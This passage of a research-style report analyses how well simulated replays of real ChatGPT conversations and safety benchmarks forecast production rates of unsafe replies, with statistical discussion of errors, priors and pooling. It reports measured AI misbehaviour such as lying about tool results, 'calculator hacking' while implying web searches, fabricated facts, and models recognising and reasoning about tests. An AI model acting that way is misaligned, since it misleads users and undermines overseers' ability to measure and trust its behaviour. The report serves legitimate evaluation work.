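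OpenAI chose its prompts because earlier models failed on them, and some of those failures probably depended on the exact wording. Rewording the prompts would then lower those models' failure rate, and the drop would show how much of the original rate came from selecting wordings that happened to cause failures.

### When a correction becomes a tuned parameter

A correction separates tuning from discrepancy only if its inputs don't come from the production rates it is supposed to predict. For sexual content, the predicted rate was 391 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 53. Lowering the assumed share of sexual requests from 5.93% to 0.8% would make the two match. That correction explains the gap if OpenAI's logs show a share of 0.8%. But if someone chose 0.8% because it fits, the share is a tuned parameter and may be compensating for a grader error or a difference in wording.

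A developer should also account for errors in the measured inputs. Suppose the share estimated from the logs is 0.8%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and the benchmark failure rate of 6.6% comes from 20 failures in about 300 prompts. The relative standard errors are 25% and about 22%, which combine to about 33%, so the prediction is 53 per 100,000 with a standard error of about 18. A measured rate of 80 per 100,000 would be compatible with that prediction, but a rate of 200 would be good evidence of a further cause, because the prediction has no fitted slope or intercept that could account for the difference.

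The model itself might also cause part of the gap, if it recognises the test and behaves differently. Reweighting prompts, fixing the grader and rewording questions can't correct for this, because the model is still being tested.

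## What did replaying real conversations show about the gap?

Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations instead of using benchmark prompts, partly so that the model wouldn't detect that it was being tested. They took conversations between users and an existing ChatGPT model, removed the model's last reply and had the next model write a new one. The share of new replies that a grader labels unsafe is their forecast of how often the next model will give unsafe replies in production. They call this method deployment simulation.

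For hate, the simulation of GPT-5.4 gave 25.1 unsafe replies per 100,000, and the measured rate was 39.0. The forecast has no fitted slope or intercept that could have absorbed part of this difference, so all of it is discrepancy, apart from sampling error.

### How the study worked

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For each new model, the researchers followed five steps:

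1. Pick user messages at random from conversations with an earlier model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each category and count how often each behaviour appears.
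5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate and self-harm. The other nine cover deception and other misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 labelled only the last reply in each conversation. For the nine deception and misalignment categories, it also read the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

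The researchers froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after the real rates were available.

### Separating the environment from the prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, for instance if a search tool behaves differently. It can also be wrong because the new model's users send different prompts from the old model's users. One extra run after release separates these causes. The researchers replay the new model's own conversations with the new model and calculate two ratios:

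environment error = simulated rate on new prompts / production rate

prompt error = simulated rate on old prompts / simulated rate on new prompts

Multiplying them gives the full error, which is the forecast divided by the production rate. The published rates for GPT-5.2 (per 100,000 replies) illustrate this. The paper doesn't state which prompts produced the rates in the third column, so their source is inferred from the paper's comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4.

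| Category | On GPT-5.1's prompts | On GPT-5.2's prompts | Production | Environment error | Prompt error | Full error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 0.80 | 1.93 | 1.55 |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 1.05 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

For hate, the environment made the rate 20% too low and the old prompts made it 93% too high, so the errors partly cancelled. If the environment had halved the rate and the old prompts had doubled it, the forecast would have been exactly right, and nobody could have found either error without the extra run.

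For sexual content and violent wrongdoing, most of the error came from the prompts and little from the environment. People may have asked GPT-5.2 for such content more often than they asked GPT-5.1. Chance may also have contributed, since 6.2 per 100,000 is only about 12 replies in a sample of 200,000.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation gave 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to this error. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating the simulated replies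 with different software from that used to serve real users, a mismatch they have since fixed.

These results may be compatible with the GPT-5.2 figures. Calculator hacking depends on how the browser tool behaves, while the rate of sexual content probably depends more on what people ask for.

A developer can't do the extra run before release, because the new model has no users yet. But it can run the old model on the old model's prompts and assume the new model will have the same environment error. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 and the real rate was 56.0. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by 56.0/37.6 gives 54, which is closer to the real rate of 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, however, the same correction makes the forecast worse, changing it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4.

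The correction factor is a tuned parameter, and it helps only if the environment error stays the same across models. Across the nine categories that also have benchmark scores, it would have reduced the typical error (geometric mean) from a factor of 2.1 to 1.9 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.5 to 1.4 for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.1, it would have increased the error from 1.4 to 1.8, mainly because extremism was so rare that its correction factor was unreliable.

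### How accurate were the forecasts?

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
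| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. In the last four rows, however, it predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the real rate rose.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error over all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the 60 forecasts and the real rates was 0.91. A high correlation was easier to reach because some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so even forecasts that are wrong by a factor of two or three usually put them in the right order.

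In the most widely quoted result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in production rates (92%), while the benchmark correctly predicted 7 (54%). These were all the changes by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next in the nine categories with benchmark scores. Three of the benchmark's six failures were for extremism, where it always predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the benchmark in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the benchmark 9 times, both hardly better than guessing.

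In a forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, but that figure combines all three releases. GPT-5.4 alone had only four large changes, and the simulation was right about all four and the benchmark about two. Most of the evidence therefore comes from forecasts made after the real rates were available.

To compare the predicted rates themselves, the researchers calculated how probable the observed number of unsafe replies was under each forecast. By this measure, the simulation beat the log-log benchmark fit in 6 of 9 categories for GPT-5.4. Non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism account for nearly all of its overall advantage.

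The researchers then tested whether the average advantage could be due to chance. They tried every combination of positive and negative signs for the category differences. Of the 512 combinations, 24 favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real data did, which gives p = 0.047.

A baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same was harder to beat. The simulation did better than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation lost about 17 times as much on fabricated facts as it gained on hate, although a developer might care more about hate. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

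A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so the result for large changes can't tell it when to prefer the simulation. The typical errors for the nine benchmark categories also vary a good deal between releases:

| Forecast | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Previous model's rate | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

### How the forecasts changed

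Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. On 20 April, after people had started using the model, they registered new forecasts from a more realistic version of the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the April forecasts were still blind. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered and doesn't mention the April revision.

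After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two mistakes. One was the coding error that had weakened the benchmark's forecasts. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. The results at each stage were:

| Version | Categories won against the previous rate | p | Categories won against the benchmark | p |
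| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The researchers were right to correct the mistakes, but doing so meant they settled the final benchmark comparison after seeing the outcomes. They say the comparison shouldn't count as confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05. The simulation didn't significantly beat the previous rate at any stage.

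The benchmark also changed. In March, OpenAI reported failure rates for non-violent wrongdoing of 16.3% for GPT-5.1 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives 1.0% and 0.7% for the same models. The fitted line for this category might have been quite different with the later scores.

OpenAI had also published early forecasts in GPT-5.4's system card. It expected real rates to be lower than the forecasts because the simulation left out OpenAI's other safeguards. The rates that Williams and colleagues later measured were higher than forecast in 10 of the 11 harmful-content categories. For sexual content, the forecast was 47 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 110. The comparison is rough because the card and the paper also give different rates for GPT-5.2 in some categories (for sexual content, 59.5 in the card and 88.7 in the paper).

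### How often did the model recognise a test?

To find out whether replayed conversations look like tests, the researchers collected GPT-5.2's replies from real use, simulation and several existing tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each conversation as real or a test. Other graders searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might monitor or grade it.

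| Source | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

Across all the existing tests, the copy classified between 98.9% and 100% of conversations as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

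The much lower figures in the third column show that a model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it unprompted. The 26.8% for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of the 15 tests in that group, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 44% of that test's conversations, compared with about 2% in the other 14 tests combined.

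Graders also judged, from reading GPT-5.2's reasoning, that these thoughts influenced its behaviour much more in the alignment tests than in real or simulated conversations. The researchers didn't compare the same requests with and without signs of a test, so they can't say how much recognising a test changes the rate of misbehaviour.

The figures also don't explain the gap for the benchmark with the fitted line, because the researchers didn't include it in this experiment. That benchmark is built from production traffic, and OpenAI says such evaluations don't have this problem. Its gap may have more to do with the choice of difficult prompts.

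Simulation can itself give a model clues that it is being tested. A commenter on Williams and colleagues' forum post says that, in both real and simulated conversations, models sometimes start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has unexpectedly changed.

### Simulating tools

Tool calls are harder to replay than chat because their results depend on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model use real tools could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses.

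They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work and GPT-5.5 redid the final turn. To make the invented responses realistic, the researchers gave the tool simulator four things:

- the original conversation, so that it could return the same result for an identical request;
- a copy of the code from the time of the task, on which it could run commands;
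- a database of past requests to tools and their responses;
- read-only access to some network services.

A GPT-5.4 grader then saw a real and a simulated version of each final turn and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that one grader couldn't tell the versions apart, but a better grader might. The researchers had also refined the instructions for the simulator and the grader over eight rounds. A more direct check is to compare the rates of misbehaviour in the simulation with the real rates. OpenAI says that when GPT-5.4 redid its own work, the simulated rates were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones.

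OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 and estimated that the model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, though nearly all the misbehaviour was minor. The company still called its simulation of ordinary ChatGPT use experimental and said that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can replay public conversations but not OpenAI's private ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used to estimate how common different requests are. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a category 63.9% of the time.

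*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The rank correlation between the models' order on WildChat and their order in production averaged 0.57 across categories.

WildChat did much worse for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. In six such categories, including calculator hacking, its errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they can't represent someone supervising a coding agent for an hour.

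Hiding the chain of thought from the grader, as outside researchers usually would have to, increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because concealed uncertainty is hard to detect without the chain of thought.

Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned answers. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two methods ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Petri tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, so this agreement could mean that ordinary chats reveal serious risks too. Sheahan and Carroll think both methods may also mainly measure common faults, such as inventing facts. They warn that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's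 models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Errors the comparison can't reveal

Using the same grader before and after release makes the rates comparable but hides the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader catches half of hateful replies. If the true rate is 40 per 100,000 in both simulation and production, the forecast and the measured rate are both 20, and the forecast looks perfect. The environment and prompt errors wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the factor of one half cancels out of both ratios. Only an independent check of the grader, such as a comparison with human labels, could reveal it.

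The production rates cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The researchers included only users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business and API customers, and any conversation with an attached file. If misbehaviour is more common in the excluded conversations, neither the forecasts nor the measured rates will reflect that.

The simulation also replaces only one reply. Everything before it comes from the old model and a user responding to that model. A new model that encourages emotional reliance a little in each reply might produce a very different conversation by the twentieth message. The researchers say that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments, but they give no figures.

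Random sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing an example. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has also had little testing. Williams and colleagues say it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in these deployments, and it was fairly common.

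All of this evidence comes from OpenAI. No independent replication or detailed criticism seems to have appeared by early October 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the results without quoting an outside expert. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's account of a model released in September, says that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and that the model produced about half as many serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't compare those warnings with what happened in real use.

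*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a related method that the bank Nubank has used for customer-service agents. Nubank's developers ran batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and found failed tool requests and a faulty server configuration before customers encountered them. They use the simulation to decide which versions to test with real customers, and say its value is "not in perfectly reproducing production". Screening versions is easier than forecasting how often problems will occur, because a simulation can reveal a broken tool even if it gets the frequency of every other problem wrong.

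## How much deployment data is needed, and how should a tuned benchmark be tested?

OpenAI measured its production rates on about 1.3 million conversations from only four deployments. More conversations let a developer measure each production rate more precisely, but it needs more deployments to better estimate how benchmark scores map to production rates and how far a new model is likely to be from that mapping.

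### Counting conversations

If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 10,000 contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. With k cases, the relative standard error of the rate is about 1/√k:

| Conversations | Expected cases | Chance of no cases | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 54,000 | 5.4 | 0.5% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
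| 200,000 | 20 | negligible | 22% |
| 700,000 | 70 | negligible | 12% |

The last two rows match the sample sizes that Williams and colleagues used, which were about 200,000 conversations for each of the three earlier models and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The second row is roughly the size of the coding simulation that OpenAI ran for GPT-6 Astra. Reducing the error to 10% requires 100 cases, or a million conversations at this rate and ten million if the behaviour is ten times rarer.

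Comparing two models takes more data than measuring one. Suppose a rate rises from 10 to 15 cases per 100,000 conversations. With 200,000 conversations from each model, the developer would expect 20 and 30 cases, a difference of 1.4 standard errors. With 700,000 from each, the difference would be 2.6 standard errors.

Williams and colleagues also worked out how common a new kind of misaligned behaviour would have to be for their search of GPT-5.4's real traffic to find it. They assumed that the search would notice any kind that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were no more than 10 new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. The threshold is the rate θ that satisfies

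Pr[Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10] = 0.005

The solution is 2.86 per 100,000, or one reply in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and only one sample in 200 would contain fewer than 10. At half that rate, 46% of samples would contain fewer than 10.

The search found no new kinds, but the threshold depends on the assumption that ten cases are enough for the search to detect a new kind. If it needed 20, the threshold would be 4.8 per 100,000. Sample size has a larger effect. Under the original assumptions, the threshold would be 10 per 100,000 with 200,000 conversations and 37 per 100,000 with 54,000.

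### Three deployments and two fitted parameters

OpenAI's line for hate has a slope and an intercept, fitted to three models. That leaves one degree of freedom, meaning a single independent piece of information about how far models scatter around the line. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was about 19 per 100,000. Its 95% prediction interval, which should contain a new model's rate 95% of the time, comes from four steps:

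1. In natural logarithms, the three production rates differ from the line by −0.625, 0.530 and 0.095. Their squares add up to 0.681.
2. Dividing by the one degree of freedom and taking the square root gives a scatter of 0.825.
3. The forecast also inherits uncertainty from the fitted line, so its standard error is 0.825 × √(1 + 1/3 + (1.740 − 1.989)²/2.381) = 0.962.
4. With one degree of freedom, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 when the scatter is known. That comes to 12.2, and exp(12.2) is about 200,000.

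The interval therefore runs from 19 divided by 200,000 to 19 multiplied by 200,000. The lower end is about one hateful reply in a billion, and the upper end is 38 hateful replies for every reply the model gives, so the interval includes every rate that anyone would have considered possible.

More conversations would hardly change this. Sampling error explains only about 0.03 of the 0.681, so unlimited conversations from the same three deployments would reduce the factor from about 200,000 to about 150,000. More deployments would help far more. Here is the factor for a new model with an average score, if the scatter stayed at 0.825:

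| Deployments in the fit | 95% interval, factor each way |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 180,000 |
| 4 | 53 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 5.9 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 |

Adding GPT-5.4 to the hate fit actually gives a factor of 33, because the estimated scatter falls to 0.73. The factor never drops below 5 in the table, because new models would still scatter around the line even if we knew it exactly. Reducing the factor further would require a better benchmark or a correction for some known cause of the scatter.

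Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, prove a similar limit for leaderboards of AI agents. They ask how reliably a benchmark ranks models when the models run inside different scaffolds. If σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MA² is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and n_a is the number of scaffolds, then even unlimited tasks give a reliability of at most

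σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/n_a)

In nine benchmarks, most of which used two scaffolds, adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by no more than about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. The same mathematics applies to safety benchmarks, with conversations in place of tasks and deployments in place of scaffolds, but the figures don't, because the nine benchmarks measure capability.

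### A rate that changes during a deployment

So far this report has treated each deployment as having a single production rate, but rates also vary from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that in the median category, weekly rates varied more within one model's deployment than between adjacent deployments. In the categories that varied most (above the 75th percentile), changing the model made more difference than the variation within a deployment.

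OpenAI can change ChatGPT's system prompt without changing the model, which confounds this comparison. A change in the weekly rate could then come from the new prompt or from different users.

Some of the weekly variation must also be chance. GPT-5's sample covers about 14 weeks, with about 14,000 conversations a week. A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear 1.4 times in an average week and not at all in about a quarter of weeks. More conversations would fix this particular problem.

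Collecting more conversations from the same period wouldn't correct for real changes over time. The GPT-5.4 measurements cover two weeks in March 2026. If the true rate varies by about 30% from week to week, a two-week average would typically be about 21% away from the long-run rate. For a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000, that is more than the 12% sampling error.

Fourteen weeks of GPT-5 data also can't count as 14 deployments, because the weeks all share one benchmark score and so contain no information about the slope. The developer can still use them to measure how much the discrepancy changes over time, provided it knows when the system prompt changed. Giving a random fraction of users the old prompt for a few weeks would separate the effect of the prompt change from the effect of changes in traffic.

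A developer could get more deployments in a similar way by running several models at once, each on a small random share of its traffic. The models would have different benchmark scores but be used under the same conditions. However, versions of one model probably have similar discrepancies, so ten of them would provide less information than ten separate releases. Deliberately exposing users to a less safe version is also hard to justify.

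### Pooling the categories

Another way to get more from three deployments is to analyse all the categories together. A hierarchical model does this by assuming that the categories' slopes come from a common distribution:

log(rate) = α_c × log(score) + β_c + δ

α_c ~ Normal(A, σ_α²), δ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Each category c has its own slope and intercept, but the analysis also estimates the average slope A, the spread σ_α of the slopes, and the typical size τ of the discrepancy. This is called partial pooling, and it gives categories with little information of their own slopes close to the average.

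The eight categories with usable scores have fitted slopes between −0.96 and 0.80. That looks like a lot of variation, but the standard errors are about 0.3 for hate and 1.5 for self-harm, and the slopes differ no more than chance would make them. A hierarchical model would therefore move most of them close to the shared slope of 0.23. The next table approximates its effect by making the categories share first τ and then the slope as well. It shows how far the 95% intervals for GPT-5.4 extend each way:

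| What the categories share | Hate | Self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | factor of 200,000 | factor of 80 |
| Size of the discrepancy | 3.7 | 200 |
| Size of the discrepancy and slope | 2.8 | 3.1 |

For hate, most of the gain comes from sharing τ, because eight categories provide eight degrees of freedom instead of one. Self-harm needs the shared slope as well as the shared τ, because GPT-5.4's score was far below the three older scores, which were too close together to determine a slope.

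The improvement comes from two new assumptions about the discrepancy. One is that its typical size is the same in every category. The squared residuals differ by a factor of almost 200 between categories, but single squared residuals vary so much by chance that this is quite compatible with a common size. The assumption can't really be tested with these data.

The other assumption is that discrepancies in different categories are independent, which is harder to believe because all the categories come from the same three models. Hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors account for 83% of the total squared residuals, and in all three GPT-5's production rate was well below the line. A single change after GPT-5, in its users or its system prompt, could explain all three discrepancies. If one cause moved every category together, the eight categories would amount to little more than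 one observation, and the intervals would be far too narrow. The blood-pressure study pooled patients in a similar way, but each patient was a separate system.

Researchers have used hierarchical models for AI evaluation in several recent papers:

- *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) pools accuracy across tasks. In its example, an ordinary bootstrap interval for the difference between two models included zero although the difference was real, because one task had very few questions. Pooling dampens that extra variability.
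- *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts with similar meanings and gives each group one success probability, so that near-duplicates don't count as independent evidence.
- *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools across the questions in a benchmark, and reports steadier estimates than from treating all questions as identical or as unrelated.
- *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted pooled and unpooled models to five tasks in a trial that compared novices who had an AI model with novices who had only the internet. Cross-validation favoured a pooled model.

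These all pool scores or success rates. Nobody seems to have published a hierarchical model of the discrepancy between benchmark scores and production rates. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related criticism that HiBayES, a framework for hierarchical analysis of evaluations, doesn't explicitly model how often each kind of request occurs in use.

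Pooling also requires some overlap in the data. Hardy and colleagues could combine nine benchmarks because the benchmarks had models and scaffolds in common. They warn that hierarchical priors will produce estimates even for comparisons that the data barely support, but that they "cannot supply empirical identification" where nothing connects the groups.

### A test procedure

A developer who wants to rely on a tuned benchmark could test it at each release as follows:

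1. Freeze the prompts, weights, grader, fitted values and scoring rule before release.
2. Forecast the production rates of a deployment that played no part in the fit.
3. Make a second forecast that simply repeats the last model's rates.
4. Redo the fitted forecast under several priors for the discrepancy.
5. Publish all the forecasts and their ranges, followed by the measured rates.

Freezing prevents anyone from retuning the benchmark to fit the outcome. It has to cover more than the slope and intercept, because the benchmark scores can also change. The scores for hate and non-violent wrongdoing both changed between system cards. For hate, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives 19.2% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5.2, up from 15.9% and 2.1%. With the new scores, the slope for hate rises from 0.16 to 0.80, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 falls from 19 to 11 per 100,000.

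Sometimes a frozen grader turns out to be wrong. For example, GPT-5.5 failed on 13.2% of the hate prompts, and OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The developer can then publish a corrected forecast beside the frozen one to show how much the correction changed.

### Holding out whole deployments

The held-out data have to come from a different deployment. If a developer fits the line to half of each model's conversations and tests it on the other half, both halves have the same discrepancies, so the test would show only whether the samples were large enough.

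Here is what happens for hate when each of the first three models is held out in turn and the line goes through the other two:

| Held-out model | Slope | Forecast per 100,000 | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 34 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.26 | 10.5 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9 | 0.013 | 17.8 |

The slope depends almost entirely on which two models remain, and the worst forecast is about 1,300 times too low. Only the last row resembles real forecasting, because the other two use later models to predict an earlier one. A developer could have run this check before GPT-5.4's release and seen that the line was unusable.

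The pooled version, with a shared slope and discrepancy size, does better, and all eight of GPT-5.4's measured rates fall within their 95% intervals. This is weak support, because it comes from one deployment and the model was chosen after the outcomes were known. Six of the eight rates were higher than forecast. That could easily be chance, but correlated discrepancies would produce the same pattern.

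Hardy and colleagues tested their pooled analysis on four benchmarks they had left out of it. Their estimates of model ability agreed with the rankings on those benchmarks better than a simple average of scores did (mean rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46), though three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

Comparing the benchmark's forecast with the last model's rate shows whether the benchmark adds anything to what the developer already knows, but the comparison takes several releases. If the two forecasts were equally good, the benchmark would have a 3% chance of being more accurate five times in a row, so that result would be reasonable evidence that it is better. The four models in OpenAI's study came out about ten weeks apart, and at that pace five more releases would take almost a year. Counting categories instead of deployments gives an answer sooner, but the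 significance test that Williams and colleagues ran on nine categories treats them as independent even though they all came from one release.

### Changing the prior

With so few deployments, the prior for the discrepancy largely determines the width of the forecast. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, illustrates this problem with a study of test coaching in eight schools. A uniform prior on the spread between schools allowed values up to and somewhat beyond about 20 points. Two other priors that people had considered uninformative strongly constrained the estimate. When there are few groups, he recommends a weakly informative prior that rules out absurd values but little else.

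Gelman also shows that a uniform prior on the spread requires at least three groups, because with fewer the posterior has infinite total probability. That minimum applies when the model estimates only an average. Estimating a slope as well requires one more group, so fitting a line for a single category requires at least four deployments, one more than OpenAI had.

For the hate forecast, suppose the developer's prior carries as much weight as four extra observations of the discrepancy. These are the results for three views of its typical size:

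| Typical discrepancy expected beforehand | 95% interval for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Factor of 1.2 | 5.6 to 65 |
| Factor of 1.6 | 3.3 to 108 |
| Factor of 2.7 | 1.0 to 345 |

(The priors are from the inverse-gamma family, which makes the arithmetic simple. Gelman objects to that family when people use it to express ignorance, but these priors are meant to be informative.)

All three intervals contain the measured rate, 39.0. But if the developer had decided to delay any release that might exceed 100 hateful replies per 100,000, it would go ahead under the first prior and delay under the other two. The benchmark data are the same in each case, so the decision would depend on an opinion about the discrepancy. Reporting all three intervals shows this dependence.

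The priors should also differ in how strongly they correlate successive models' discrepancies. mogp-emulator's documentation warns that the same observations can often support one fit with small, weakly correlated discrepancies and another with large, strongly correlated ones. For a benchmark, weakly correlated discrepancies tend to return to their average with the next model, while strongly correlated ones stay close to the last value. The hate forecasts of 15 and 48, with the slope fixed at 1, rest on these two assumptions.

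The documentation also gives an example with 11 observations and three unknown discrepancy settings, and says that inference will probably be imprecise without precise and reliable prior information. Inference would be much harder for a benchmark fitted to three deployments.

### Faults that the procedure can miss

Each part of the test reveals a different fault:

| Fault | What reveals it |
| --- | --- |
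| Someone adjusted the benchmark after seeing the outcome | The frozen record |
| The mapping fits past models but not new ones | Held-out deployments |
| The score adds nothing to the last production rate | The previous-rate forecast |
| The conclusion depends on an assumed discrepancy | Repeating the forecast under other priors |

The test would not reveal a grader that misses the same cases before and after release, misbehaviour in traffic that the developer doesn't sample, or failures too rare to appear in the sample.

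The procedure can also fail to separate tuning from discrepancy. For hate, slopes of 0.16 and 1 gave such similar forecasts for GPT-5.4 that the measured rate was little help in choosing between them. A model with a much lower benchmark score would have been a better test, because the two forecasts would have differed more. Until a developer releases such a model, further tests may not distinguish the two slopes either.

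Passing the test is also evidence only about models like those already tested. If the developer trains the next model directly on prompts like the benchmark's, or gives it new tools, the discrepancy may change in ways that earlier deployments could not have shown. The developer would discover the change from the production rate after release.
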